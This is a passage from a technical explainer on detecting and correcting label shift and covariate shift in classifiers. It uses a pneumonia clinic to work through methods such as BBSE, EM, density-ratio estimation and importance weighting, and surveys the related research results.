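and each sum runs over the true classes y. The second step uses the label shift assumption. The prediction depends on the true class only through the image, so if the images within each class are distributed as before, so are the predictions. The third step multiplies and divides by p(y), which brings in the importance weight w(y), the ratio of a class's target frequency to its source frequency.

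In matrix form this is μ = Cw. Here μ lists how often the model predicts each class in the target batch, and C is the confusion matrix from held-out source data. For the clinic, C is:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 0.080 | 0.045 |
| Model does not | 0.020 | 0.855 |

Solving for the weights gives

w = C⁻¹μ

With μ = (0.20, 0.80), the weights are 2 for pneumonia and 0.889 for no pneumonia. These weights satisfy the top row, since 0.080 × 2 + 0.045 × 0.889 = 0.20.

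BBSE rests on three assumptions:

1. The change is a label shift.
2. Every class that occurs in the target also occurs in the source.
3. The confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, this means that the sensitivity differs from the false positive rate. With more, no class's pattern of predictions may be a mixture of the other classes' patterns.

The model can be biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated, as long as its errors are known and stay the same.

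The same assumptions explain why a test on the predictions is enough to detect label shift. If the model predicts each label as often in the target as in the source, weights of 1 solve the equation. An invertible matrix allows only one solution, so the class frequencies cannot have changed. At the clinic, each extra percentage point of prevalence raises the flag rate by 0.75 points, so any change in prevalence also changes the flag rate.

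Lipton and colleagues tested for label shift on MNIST by removing some of the fives from the source data and running a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a small network's outputs. With half the fives removed, this test had more power than a kernel test on the images. It nearly matched a test that used the true labels, and further training of the network increased the test's power.

### Correcting the scores

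Once the weights are known, Bayes' rule turns an old score into a new one:

q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σ w(y′) p(y′|x)

A patient whose pneumonia score was 0.50 now gets (2 × 0.50) / (2 × 0.50 + 0.889 × 0.50) = 0.69. The corrected score is right only if the original score was calibrated, so an operator may estimate the prevalence well and still get poor individual scores.

A hospital that already knows its local class frequencies does not need to estimate them. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether an infection will resist an antibiotic before the laboratory culture results are ready. It adjusts the model's scores to each hospital's resistance rate, taken from the antibiogram, a summary of how often the hospital's bacteria resist each drug. The adjustment assumes that the hospitals differ only by label shift.

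Lipton and colleagues instead retrained the model, weighting each training example by w(y). (Correction for covariate shift works similarly, but its weights depend on the input.) Retraining takes more compute and often achieves little with deep networks. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, note that the effect of the weights fades as training continues. Later researchers therefore mostly adjust the scores instead. Either correction can make predictions worse when nothing has shifted, because the estimated weights will differ from 1 by chance, so Lipton and colleagues advise correcting only after a test detects a shift.

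### How a new scanner breaks the method

Suppose prevalence stays at 10%, but the clinic buys a scanner whose images double the model's false positive rate from 5% to 10%. The model now flags 0.80 × 10% + 0.10 × 90% = 17% of patients. The staff don't know that the false positive rate has changed, so they estimate prevalence as (0.17 − 0.05)/0.75 = 16% and conclude that pneumonia has become much more common.

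The clinic cannot detect the mistake from the flags, because every share of flags between 5% and 80% fits some prevalence. The correction then makes the scores worse. The share of flagged patients who have pneumonia fell from 64% with the old scanner to 47% with the new one, because all the extra flags are false. The correction instead raises the estimate to 75%, so the clinic would have been better off not correcting the model.

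### How much data the estimate needs

Even when the assumptions hold, the estimate contains chance error. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total squared error of the weights is at most a constant times

(1/σ²) × ( ‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m )

where n is the number of labelled source examples, m the number of target examples and k the number of classes. More data of both kinds shrinks the error. A larger shift increases it, through the size of the true weights, ‖w‖. The remaining factor, σ, is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. It measures how little the predictions may change when the class weights change. If it is close to zero, the predictions carry almost no information about some change in the classes, and dividing by σ² magnifies the noise.

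For a perfect classifier, σ equals the frequency of the rarest source class. At this clinic, that would be 0.10, but the actual matrix gives 0.079. At the August clinic, where 0.1% of patients had pneumonia, σ would be 0.001 even for a perfect classifier, and 1/σ² would be a million. The bound describes a worst case, but it supports the researchers' advice to build training sets with equal class frequencies where possible.

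Chance error in the share of patients flagged has a similar effect. If the model flags 20% of a batch of 1,000 patients, that share is uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points either way, and dividing by 0.75 makes the prevalence estimate uncertain by 3.3 points. For a poor model that flagged 50% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones, the divisor would be 0.10, and the uncertainty would exceed 30 points.

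Lipton and colleagues suggest several ways to handle a confusion matrix that is singular or nearly so. Their algorithm leaves all weights at 1 when σ falls below a set limit. An operator can also use the "soft" version of BBSE, which replaces predicted labels with the model's average probabilities and helps when the model never ranks a rare class first. Another option is to merge classes that the model cannot tell apart, which gives up estimates of their separate frequencies but allows good estimates for the other classes.

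The formula can give impossible estimates. If the model flags only 4% of the clinic's patients, the estimated prevalence is −1.3%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, because a negative weight in retraining would reward the model for getting those examples wrong. A negative estimate can also be a warning that the assumed error rates are wrong. According to Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator, estimates below zero or above one are inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the test clears). A rate of 4% could be due to chance among 1,000 patients, but if it occurs among 100,000, the false positive rate must have changed.

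Lipton and colleagues drew the new class frequencies in their experiments from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions. A smaller value of its parameter α tends to make the frequencies more uneven. In Zhang and colleagues' ten-class examples, α = 10 produces frequencies between 6% and 13%, while α = 0.1 gives one class 44% and six classes less than 1% each.

On MNIST, BBSE's error fell faster with more data than the error of kernel mean matching, which looks for weights that make the source images resemble the target images. Kernel mean matching was also too slow for more than about 8,000 examples. With very little data, BBSE did worse than kernel mean matching because it has to reserve half the labelled examples for the confusion matrix. On CIFAR-10, where the only comparison was with an unweighted classifier, retraining with BBSE's weights improved accuracy.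 The researchers created every shift by resampling the same images, so the results measure how well BBSE works when the label shift assumption holds exactly.

### The maximum-likelihood alternative

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed another estimator in 2002. It uses the model's probabilities and no confusion matrix:

1. Take the source class frequencies as the starting estimate.
2. Adjust every score in the target batch to the current estimate, using Bayes' rule as above.
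3. Average the adjusted scores. The average is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

This is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm that searches for the class frequencies that make the observed batch most probable. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) notes that Saerens and colleagues also used it to derive a test for label shift that compares the batch's likelihood with and without a change in class frequencies.

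Suppose the clinic's model gives only two scores, both calibrated, 0.64 to the patients it flags and 0.023 to the rest. With 20% of patients flagged, the average score is 0.20 × 0.64 + 0.80 × 0.023 = 14.6%, which replaces the initial estimate of 10%. Adjusting the scores to that prevalence raises them to 0.73 and 0.035, and their average is 17.4%. The next rounds give 18.8% and 19.5%, and the estimate settles at 20%, the same answer as before.

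*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) proved that the likelihood is concave, so the search cannot get stuck at a lesser peak. The procedure also takes little computation, because it works only on the scores and requires no retraining.

### Why calibration matters

The algorithm treats the model's scores as accurate probabilities. Suppose the clinic's model is overconfident and gives the patients it flags a score of 0.90 instead of 0.64. On a batch with no shift, where the model flags the usual 12.5% of patients, the prevalence estimate would settle at 14.7% instead of 10%.

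To prevent such errors, Alexandari and colleagues made two changes, one of which was to use the model's average score on held-out source data as the source frequency, instead of counting the true labels. The overconfident model averages 13.3% on both that data and an unshifted batch, so the weight is 1 and no correction is made. This removes the false correction but not the whole error, since with 20% flagged, the weight would be 1.68 instead of 2.

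They also recalibrated the scores. The usual method, temperature scaling, makes the probabilities less extreme by dividing all of a network's internal scores by one number chosen on held-out data. It can leave the average probability too high for some classes and too low for others. Bias-corrected temperature scaling adds a constant for each class to remove this imbalance. Vector scaling also gives each class its own multiplier.

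The table gives the median squared error of the estimated weights in some of their experiments. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), the shift was extreme, with α = 0.1. The third dataset contains retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, and its share of healthy eyes rose from 73% to 90%. RLLS is a regularised version of BBSE, explained below.

| Estimator | Calibration | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Retina |
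|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | None | 0.0080 | 1.72 | 0.057 |
| BBSE (soft) | None | 0.0009 | 0.44 | 0.026 |
| RLLS (soft) | None | 0.0009 | 0.29 | 0.024 |
| EM | Temperature scaling | 0.0069 | 0.30 | 0.053 |
| EM | Bias-corrected | 0.0002 | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| BBSE (soft) | Bias-corrected | 0.0010 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| RLLS (soft) | Bias-corrected | 0.0009 | 0.24 | 0.022 |

EM was the worst of the three by a wide margin without calibration but the best with bias correction, which helped BBSE and RLLS less. But when the share of healthy eyes fell to 50% instead, EM did better than BBSE even without calibration, and under mild shifts on CIFAR-100, RLLS was slightly ahead when samples were large.

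Adjusting the scores with the EM estimate raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly 6 percentage points under extreme shift, but by less than 1 point under mild shift. On the retina photographs it added about 4 to 5 points. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, however, adjustment raised accuracy only slightly under extreme shift and made no significant difference otherwise. Under extreme shift it also markedly lowered the average recall, which is the share of each class that the model finds, averaged equally over all classes. The adjustment moves doubtful cases towards the common classes, which is right when the goal is to get the most answers correct, but not when a clinic's main concern is to avoid missing a rare disease.

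The effect of poor calibration depends on its form. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports a simulation with deliberately distorted scores. The EM estimate got worse as the distortion grew, especially when the scores were underconfident, but it stayed far closer to the true frequencies than no correction did. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) gives theoretical results for finite samples that support the robustness seen in practice.

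### What BBSE throws away

At first, theory did not explain why EM did better. BBSE had been proved consistent (with unlimited data it finds the true weights), but EM with an estimated model had not. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gave conditions under which EM is consistent too. The confusion matrix built from the model's probabilities must be invertible, and the model must be calibrated for all classes jointly, not just for each class separately. That is, among all inputs that receive the same list of class probabilities, each class must occur as often as the list states.

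They then showed that both methods look for the weights that make reweighted source outputs match the target outputs. The methods differ in the outputs they use. Basic BBSE replaces each list of probabilities with the top label, so patients with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 each count as one flag. The confusion matrix provides a kind of calibration, because it gives the true rate of pneumonia among flagged patients, but it gives all of them the same rate. The two-score model in the EM example had exactly this form, so both methods gave 20%.

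To test whether this loss of detail explained the gap, Garg and colleagues ran the maximum-likelihood method on scores calibrated with the confusion matrix. Its error was then about the same as BBSE's for every sample size and shift they tried. With finer calibration, the error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. In a simulation where they knew the true probabilities, the error fell as they sorted the scores into more bins.

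One error bound for EM has a term for the limited size of the target batch and a term for miscalibration. More target data reduces only the first. A clinic with many X-rays but few held-out diagnoses might therefore do better with BBSE, whose consistency doesn't depend on calibration.

### Newer estimators

Regularised Learning under Label Shifts (RLLS), published in 2019, solves the same equation as BBSE but adds a penalty for weights far from 1. The penalty limits extreme estimates when data are scarce, but also causes RLLS to underestimate some real shifts.

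In *ELSA*, Tian, Zhang and Zhao (2023) sought the accuracy of calibrated EM without the calibration step. They choose a function h of the input and find weights that make the weighted average of h over the source equal its plain average over the target. If h is the model's probabilities, this is essentially the soft version of BBSE. ELSA instead derives h from statistical theory on how to keep the error small, and still only requires solving linear equations. In their experiments, it did better than BBSE, RLLS and uncalibrated EM, and about as well as calibrated EM in less time.

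Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization*, penalise the network for overconfident predictions during training, so that its probabilities better suit the maximum-likelihood step. They also apply the method to groups of institutions that cannot pool their data. Each institution estimates its own ratios and shares only those. They report improvements of up to 20% over existing methods in such settings.

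LEIP, a procedure by Zhang and colleagues, first estimates the class frequencies by counting the predicted labels of the most confident examples, since those predictions are least likely to be wrong. It then goes through the remaining examples from most to least confident, adjusts each example's scores to the current estimate, and adds the resulting top label to the count. Finally, it adjusts the scores of all the examples to the final count. Because it counts only top labels, LEIP is less sensitive than EM to the exact probabilities.

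On CIFAR-10, with vector scaling and 2,500 held-out examples, LEIP's mean squared error was about a third of EM's under mild shift (0.00035 against 0.00103). Under extreme shift, their errors were close (0.00078 for LEIP and 0.00089 for EM). When scores were uncalibrated and the shift was extreme, RLLS did much better than both. LEIP counts each example's top label and ignores the chance that the example belongs to another class, so it needs a fairly accurate classifier. Such classifiers are available for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not for many medical tasks.

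The comparison also depends on whether one estimates the source label frequencies by counting the true labels. Zhang and colleagues got better results for EM and LEIP with counting, whereas Alexandari and colleagues had found that counting could make EM harmful when the calibration lacked bias correction. An operator would have to try the methods with and without counting on held-out data.

Other recent work extends the methods to outcomes other than classes. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) generalises the EM algorithm to numerical outcomes and studies a broader assumption that includes both label shift and covariate shift. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) deals with the time until an event such as death, where some outcomes are still unknown when the study ends.

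### How uncertain are the weights?

All these methods return a single best estimate. In *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, Li, Han and Ma (2026) compute a range instead. They put a confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and every predicted frequency, and keep all the non-negative weights compatible with those intervals. These constraints are linear inequalities, so linear programming can find the smallest and largest possible value of each weight. The confidence guarantee holds for any sample size, provided that the shift is a label shift.

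With 1,000 labelled source patients and 1,000 target patients, the 95% range for the clinic's pneumonia weight of 2 would run from about 1 to more than 3.5. This is very cautious, since directly comparing 125 flags with 200 would clearly show that something had changed. The range is wide because the method treats each entry separately and allows for the worst combination. Li and colleagues acknowledge that joint constraints would narrow the range but make it harder to compute. An earlier method, which carries the intervals through the matrix inversion, produces even wider intervals. In simulations with 200 or more classes, they were on average roughly 2,000 times as long.

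The researchers used the ranges to build prediction sets, which list several possible labels and should contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. With 100 source and 100 target examples, sets based on BBSE's single estimate contained the right label in well under 90% of cases. Sets that allowed for the whole range contained it in more than 90%, but they were larger.

Li and colleagues also tested a natural shift using nuImages, a collection of photographs from self-driving cars, with Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. Even with the true class weights, the prediction sets contained the right label less than 90% of the time, which suggests that the same kinds of object look different in the two cities. The sets based on ranges of weights did reach 90%, because their extra width compensated for part of this violation of the label shift assumption. Li and colleagues warn that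 the extra width shrinks as samples grow, so a violation hidden in small samples can become apparent with more data.

### Testing the label shift assumption

Lipton and colleagues describe a check that needs no new labels. If label shift holds, the source examples, reweighted by the estimated weights, should look like the target batch. The maximum mean discrepancy can measure how much they differ. The comparison has to use more than the predicted labels, because BBSE chooses the weights to make those match. At the clinic with the new scanner, the reweighted old flags would match the new ones exactly, but the old X-rays might differ visibly from the new X-rays.

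*Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) gives a similar test for two classes and a single score. Under label shift, the target score distribution must be a mixture of the two classes' source score distributions. If no mixing proportion fits, the assumption is false. But the paper gives an example in which a proportion fits although the assumption is false, so these tests can refute label shift but not confirm it. This agrees with Tasche's result that unlabeled target data cannot determine the kind of shift.

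A few diagnoses from the new period help a great deal in checking for label shift. Among 200 healthy patients from the new scanner, the clinic should see about 20 false flags rather than the 10 expected under label shift. The clinic can also check the AUC, the probability that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) states that label shift leaves the AUC unchanged, so a changed AUC rules label shift out. But the change can be easy to miss in a small sample. If the clinic uses only the yes-or-no flags, for example, the new scanner lowers the AUC only from 0.875 to 0.85.

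An operator who has a specific correction in mind can also test it. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) presents a test with no fixed sample size, so the operator can check the result as often as they like without raising the false alarm rate. The test can confirm a proposed shift, but estimating one requires a method such as BBSE.

Few published comparisons show how the estimators behave when the label shift assumption fails. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that researchers have tested most class-frequency estimators under label shift but have paid considerably less attention to covariate and concept shift.

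### When a new class appears

BBSE and EM both assume that every target example belongs to one of the classes in the training data. Suppose a new lung disease reaches the clinic and accounts for 10% of patients, the model flags half of them, and pneumonia is as common as before among the other patients. The model then flags 0.90 × 12.5% + 0.10 × 50% = 16.25% of all patients, and the formula gives a pneumonia prevalence of 15%, although the true prevalence is 9%.

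*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) defines a version of the problem in which the known classes undergo label shift and the target may contain one additional class. The task is to estimate the frequency of every class, including the new one, and to train a classifier that recognises them all. If the new class is absent, this is ordinary label shift. If the source has only one class, it becomes positive-unlabelled learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) treats the same problem with statistical models.

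A new class makes the problem harder because we don't know what its X-rays look like. Any fraction of the apparent pneumonia cases could belong to a new disease that looks exactly like pneumonia, and unlabelled X-rays could not rule this out. The class frequencies can be determined uniquely only with a further assumption, for example that some kinds of X-ray occur in a known class but never in the new one. Several new diseases would be counted as one class, and separating them would again require diagnoses.

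## Correcting for covariate shift by reweighting

Correcting for covariate shift requires a weight for every possible input, rather than one per class as in label shift, because any kind of input may have become more or less common. That many weights are hard to estimate, and researchers disagree about whether a good model needs them.

### Making old data stand in for new

Suppose 80% of the patients in a clinic's source data are young and 20% are old. The clinic then opens a branch in a retirement town, where the proportions are reversed. The two sites differ only in their mix of ages, and the correct diagnosis for a given X-ray and age is the same at both. The model misdiagnoses 5% of young patients and 25% of old ones. Its error rate is therefore 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 25% = 9% on the source data but 0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 25% = 21% at the branch.

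The branch has no diagnoses yet, but the source data can give the same answer if each patient counts according to how much more common such patients are at the branch. A young patient gets a weight of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 and an old one a weight of 0.80/0.20 = 4:

0.80 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.20 × 4 × 25% = 1% + 20% = 21%

Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced this correction for covariate shift in 2000. Let the loss ℓ(f(x), y) measure how wrong the model f is on one example, and let the risk be the average loss. Under covariate shift, q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x), so

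target risk = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) q(x) p(y|x) = Σ w(x) ℓ(f(x), y) p(x) p(y|x), where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

and the sums run over all inputs and labels. The second step multiplies and divides by p(x). The result is the average over the source distribution of each loss times its importance weight w(x), so the clinic can estimate it from labelled source data alone.

The identity can estimate a deployed model's accuracy, but its main use is in training. Importance-weighted training chooses the model that minimises

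(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

over n labelled source examples. For the branch, an error on an old patient would cost 16 times as much as an error on a young one.

### The cost in data

The weighted estimate is right on average, but it depends mostly on the 20% of source patients who are old. The effective sample size expresses the loss of precision:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If every outcome has variance v, a weighted average has variance v Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)², the same as a plain average of n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² examples. With 1,000 source patients, the weights add up to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 4 = 1,000, and their squares add up to 50 + 3,200 = 3,250. The effective sample size is 1,000²/3,250, or about 308, so the clinic's 1,000 diagnoses carry about as much information about the branch as 308 diagnoses made there.

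### Estimating the ratio

Counting works for age groups but not for X-rays, because each X-ray consists of thousands of numbers and no two are the same. If the clinic modelled p(x) and q(x) separately and divided one by the other, a small error in p(x) would greatly change the ratio where p(x) is close to zero. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) list three families of methods that avoid this problem by estimating the ratio directly. All three use only unlabelled inputs from the source and the target.

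Kernel mean matching chooses the weights that minimise the maximum mean discrepancy between the weighted source examples and the target examples, while keeping the weights non-negative and their average close to 1. The basic version gives a weight for each source example but no formula for weighting other inputs. Lipton and colleagues compared kernel mean matching with BBSE.

Direct density-ratio fitting starts from a flexible function ŵ(x) and adjusts it to match the ratio. Ideally it would minimise the squared distance between ŵ and the true w, which is unknown. But expanding the square gives

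E_p[(ŵ − w)²] = E_p[ŵ²] − 2 E_q[ŵ] + constant

where E_p and E_q are averages over the source and the target. The middle term follows from Shimodaira's identity, by which the source average of w times ŵ equals the target average of ŵ. The clinic can estimate both averages from its samples, and the constant does not affect which ŵ is best.

Another version, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), maximises the average logarithm of ŵ over the target examples while holding its average over the source examples at 1. With two age groups, it maximises 0.20 log ŵ(young) + 0.80 log ŵ(old) subject to 0.80 ŵ(young) + 0.20 ŵ(old) = 1. The solution is again ŵ(young) = 0.25 and ŵ(old) = 4.

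A domain classifier can also provide the ratio. If c(x) is the probability it assigns to x being a target example, then by Bayes' rule

w(x) = (n/m) × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

where n and m are the numbers of source and target examples in its training data. With 1,000 of each, there are 200 old patients from the source and 800 from the target, so c is 0.80 for an old patient and the odds are 4. For this use, unlike detection, the classifier's probabilities must be calibrated. Errors near 1 are especially costly, because a probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and a probability of 0.99 gives 99.

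### Large ratios and missing inputs

The effective sample size falls quickly as the source and target distributions move apart. If both are normal with the same standard deviation and their means are d standard deviations apart, n source examples give an effective sample size of roughly n/e^(d²). That is 37% of n at one standard deviation, 1.8% at two, and about n/8,000 at three. Small shifts in many inputs also add up. If ten independent inputs each shift by one standard deviation, the effective sample size is only about n/22,000.

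The ratio may also have no upper limit. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give an example where source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target density is −log(x). The ratio is 4.6 at x = 0.01 and 13.8 at x = 0.000001, and it grows without limit as x approaches 0. Much of the earlier theory assumed either that the ratio has a known upper limit or that the analyst knows the ratio exactly.

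Liu and colleagues first estimate a relative ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of target and source:

r(x) = q(x) / (α q(x) + (1 − α) p(x))

This weight can never exceed 1/α. With α = ½, an ordinary weight of 4 becomes 1.6 and a weight of 100 becomes 1.98. They cut off estimates that come too close to the limit, then convert the rest back to ordinary weights. The cut-off is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors near the limit, where 1.98 converts to 99 but 1.99 converts to 199. They prove that regression with these weights converges at a near-optimal rate given enough unlabelled data.

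No such method helps with inputs that the source never produced. Suppose 10% of the branch's patients are children and the source data contain none. Even with perfect weights, the clinic could estimate the error only for the other 90%. If that error is 21%, the overall error could be anything from 18.9% to 28.9%.

The weights may give little warning, because no source patient is a child and so none gets a huge weight. The true weights would average 0.90 over the source data instead of 1, but KLIEP removes this clue by forcing the average to be 1. The clinic would do better to look at the domain classifier's probabilities for the new patients, since those for children should be close to 1.

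### Flattening the weights

A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. This brings the weights closer together, which increases the effective sample size but corrects only part of the shift. The table shows the results for the 1,000 source patients.

| λ | Weight of a young patient | Weight of an old patient | Old patients' share of total weight | Estimated error at the branch | Effective sample size |
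|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 9% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 15% | 640 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 80% | 21% | 308 |

With λ = 0.5, the clinic's effective sample size would be about twice as large as with full weights, but its estimate would be 6 percentage points too low. The best exponent depends on the size of the shift, the noise in the outcomes and how well the model can fit the true relationship, and the clinic knows none of these exactly.

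Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, combine models trained with different exponents on the importance weights, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. They choose the mixture by favouring predictions close to those of the fully weighted model, which has the least bias, while penalising variance. They prove that if the linear model cannot fit the truth exactly, their mixture does as well as the best possible one, given enough data. If it can, a stronger penalty moves the mixture towards the unweighted model.

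In a test on US birth records, a linear model was trained on 50 to 200 births from 2016 to predict birth weight from information such as the mother's age, smoking and length of pregnancy. It then made predictions for births in 2024. Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, and averaging did best, but the differences were small. With 50 births, full weighting raised the mean squared error by about 0.003 kg² compared with no weighting, and averaging lowered it by about 0.0009 kg². In simulations where the model was too simple to capture the true relationship, no weighting did well when data were few and noisy, and stronger weighting became more useful as the noise fell.

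Another way to limit large weights is to cap them. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) prove that a model can converge faster with a well-chosen cap than with the true weights. On the birth records, capping the weights at their 90th percentile changed the results very little.

### Ignoring irrelevant shifts

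Some of the variation in the weights is unnecessary. If the branch's scanner leaves a wider black border around each X-ray, the border changes the density ratio but is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Jiao and colleagues calculate the effect of such shifts in a simple model where each input lies between 0 and 1 and its shift has strength τ, between −1 and 1. With full weights, each irrelevant input multiplies the main term of the excess error by 1 + τ²/3. For τ = 0.9 that is an increase of 27%, and ten such inputs together would multiply the term by about 11. This increase would occur even if the clinic knew the density ratio exactly.

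Their remedy is to calculate the weights in a learned representation, a short list of numbers that a network extracts from each input:

1. Train the network on labelled source data to keep the information that predicts the label.
2. Estimate the density ratio between source and target representations with a domain classifier.
3. Train the final predictor on the representations, using those weights.

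If the representation keeps everything relevant to the label, each new weight is the average of the original weights over all inputs with the same representation. This averaging removes irrelevant variation without changing the target risk. If the representation drops something that matters in the target data, the best prediction for the same representation may differ between the source and target, and weighting representations cannot correct that.

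The method had the highest accuracy of four variants on six datasets. On simulated data shaped like two interlocking moons, it reached 91%. The same kind of representation reached 85% without weights, and weights calculated from the original inputs lowered that to 82%.

The results were worse for networks that had already been trained on a large image collection, which is how developers usually build image classifiers. On photographs from four sources, with each source in turn as the target, the method did worse than unweighted training on three. On one target, it reached 77%, compared with 88% for unweighted training. Jiao and colleagues note that these photographs may not satisfy the covariate shift assumption.

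### When does a model need weights?

Suppose 5% of young patients and 25% of old ones have pneumonia, and a crude model gives every patient the same risk. Unweighted training on the source data would set that risk to 9%, while weighting would raise it to 21%, the best single figure for the branch. A model with a separate risk for each age group would learn 5% and 25% with or without weights.

Suppose instead that 10% of patients in each group have pneumonia. The single-risk model is then correct, and weighting makes its estimate less precise. With 1,000 patients, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points without weights and 1.7 points with them, because weighting reduces the effective sample size to 308.

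A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true relation p(y|x), and misspecified otherwise. Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. As Gogolashvili and colleagues explain, Shimodaira showed in 2000 that this method needs no weights if the model is well specified, but that a misspecified model needs them to find the best approximation for the target. That result concerned very large samples and compared only weighted versions of maximum likelihood.

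Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended it to finite samples and to every possible method. They prove that, for a wide range of well-specified models with enough data, the excess target risk of unweighted maximum likelihood is at most about a constant times

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

up to a logarithmic factor. Here n is the number of source examples, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much one source or target example reveals about each parameter. The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal of the combined matrix. For the model with two age-group risks, the trace is 0.20/0.80 + 0.80/0.20 = 4.25, compared with 2 if nothing had shifted. The shift therefore roughly doubles the bound, mainly because the source data contain few old patients.

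Ge and colleagues also prove that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, even when the density ratio is unbounded. Weighting cannot make up for the missing old patients, and only more data about them would help. They also show that when the model is misspecified, unweighted maximum likelihood is no longer the best choice, and the weighted version is then optimal in certain worst cases if the ratio is bounded.

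The disagreement is partly about whether modern models are well specified. Ge and colleagues argue that large models can represent so many relations that they are approximately well specified. Gogolashvili and colleagues answer that flexible models can still be misspecified, for instance when they contain only smooth functions and the true relation has a sudden jump. They studied kernel ridge regression, a method that fits flexible curves, and proved that it converges to the best approximation for the source without weights and for the target with them. The two approximations become more alike as the model becomes more flexible. A clinic with a simple risk score based on five measurements therefore has more reason to use weights than one with a large network.

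### Why weights fade in deep networks

In large networks, the weights also lose their effect during training, as already noted for label shift. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 images, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs early in training, but had no clear effect after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning, and in image networks trained with 5% of their images deliberately mislabelled.

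Weights tell a model which errors matter most, but a large network can label every training example correctly and so has no errors to trade off. Training then continues to increase each example's margin m, the score by which the network favours the right label. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example with a large margin has a loss of about e^(−m). A weight of 4 changes this to

4e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 1.39))

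which is the loss of an unweighted example with a margin 1.39 smaller. This makes a real difference when margins are around 2, but almost none when they reach 100.

When a straight boundary can separate the classes, training a linear classifier eventually moves its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why weights cannot affect this final position. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies at the same point do not change which boundary is farthest from the nearest examples.

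Byrd and Lipton used weights by class, as for label shift, but the argument about margins also applies to weights that depend on the input. They also point out that the fading of the weights' effect may be harmless. If a network has learned the right answer for every kind of input, changing how common each kind is does not change the best predictions.

The effect of the weights also takes time to fade. Developers usually train the language model in this study on a new task for three or four epochs, but its predictions under extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. Lipton and colleagues trained for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, so their label shift weights probably still had some effect. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) examines this early phase of training. The drawback of stopping early is that the strength of the correction then depends on the length of training,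 which is unrelated to the size of the shift.

The same objection applies to L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments it restored some of the effect of the weights, probably because it keeps the margins from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect. Leaving out some examples of one class changed the predictions permanently. The branch could do this by keeping the 200 old patients and only 50 of the 800 young ones, but the clinic would then train on 250 patients instead of an effective sample size of 308.

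### The replies to Byrd and Lipton

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved for linear classifiers that weights do not change the final boundary on separable data, but do change how quickly training approaches it. The bound on the remaining distance shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving it can require going from a thousand steps to a million. Real training stops long before the limit, when weights can still affect the boundary. They also permanently affect how the model fits any part of the data it cannot separate.

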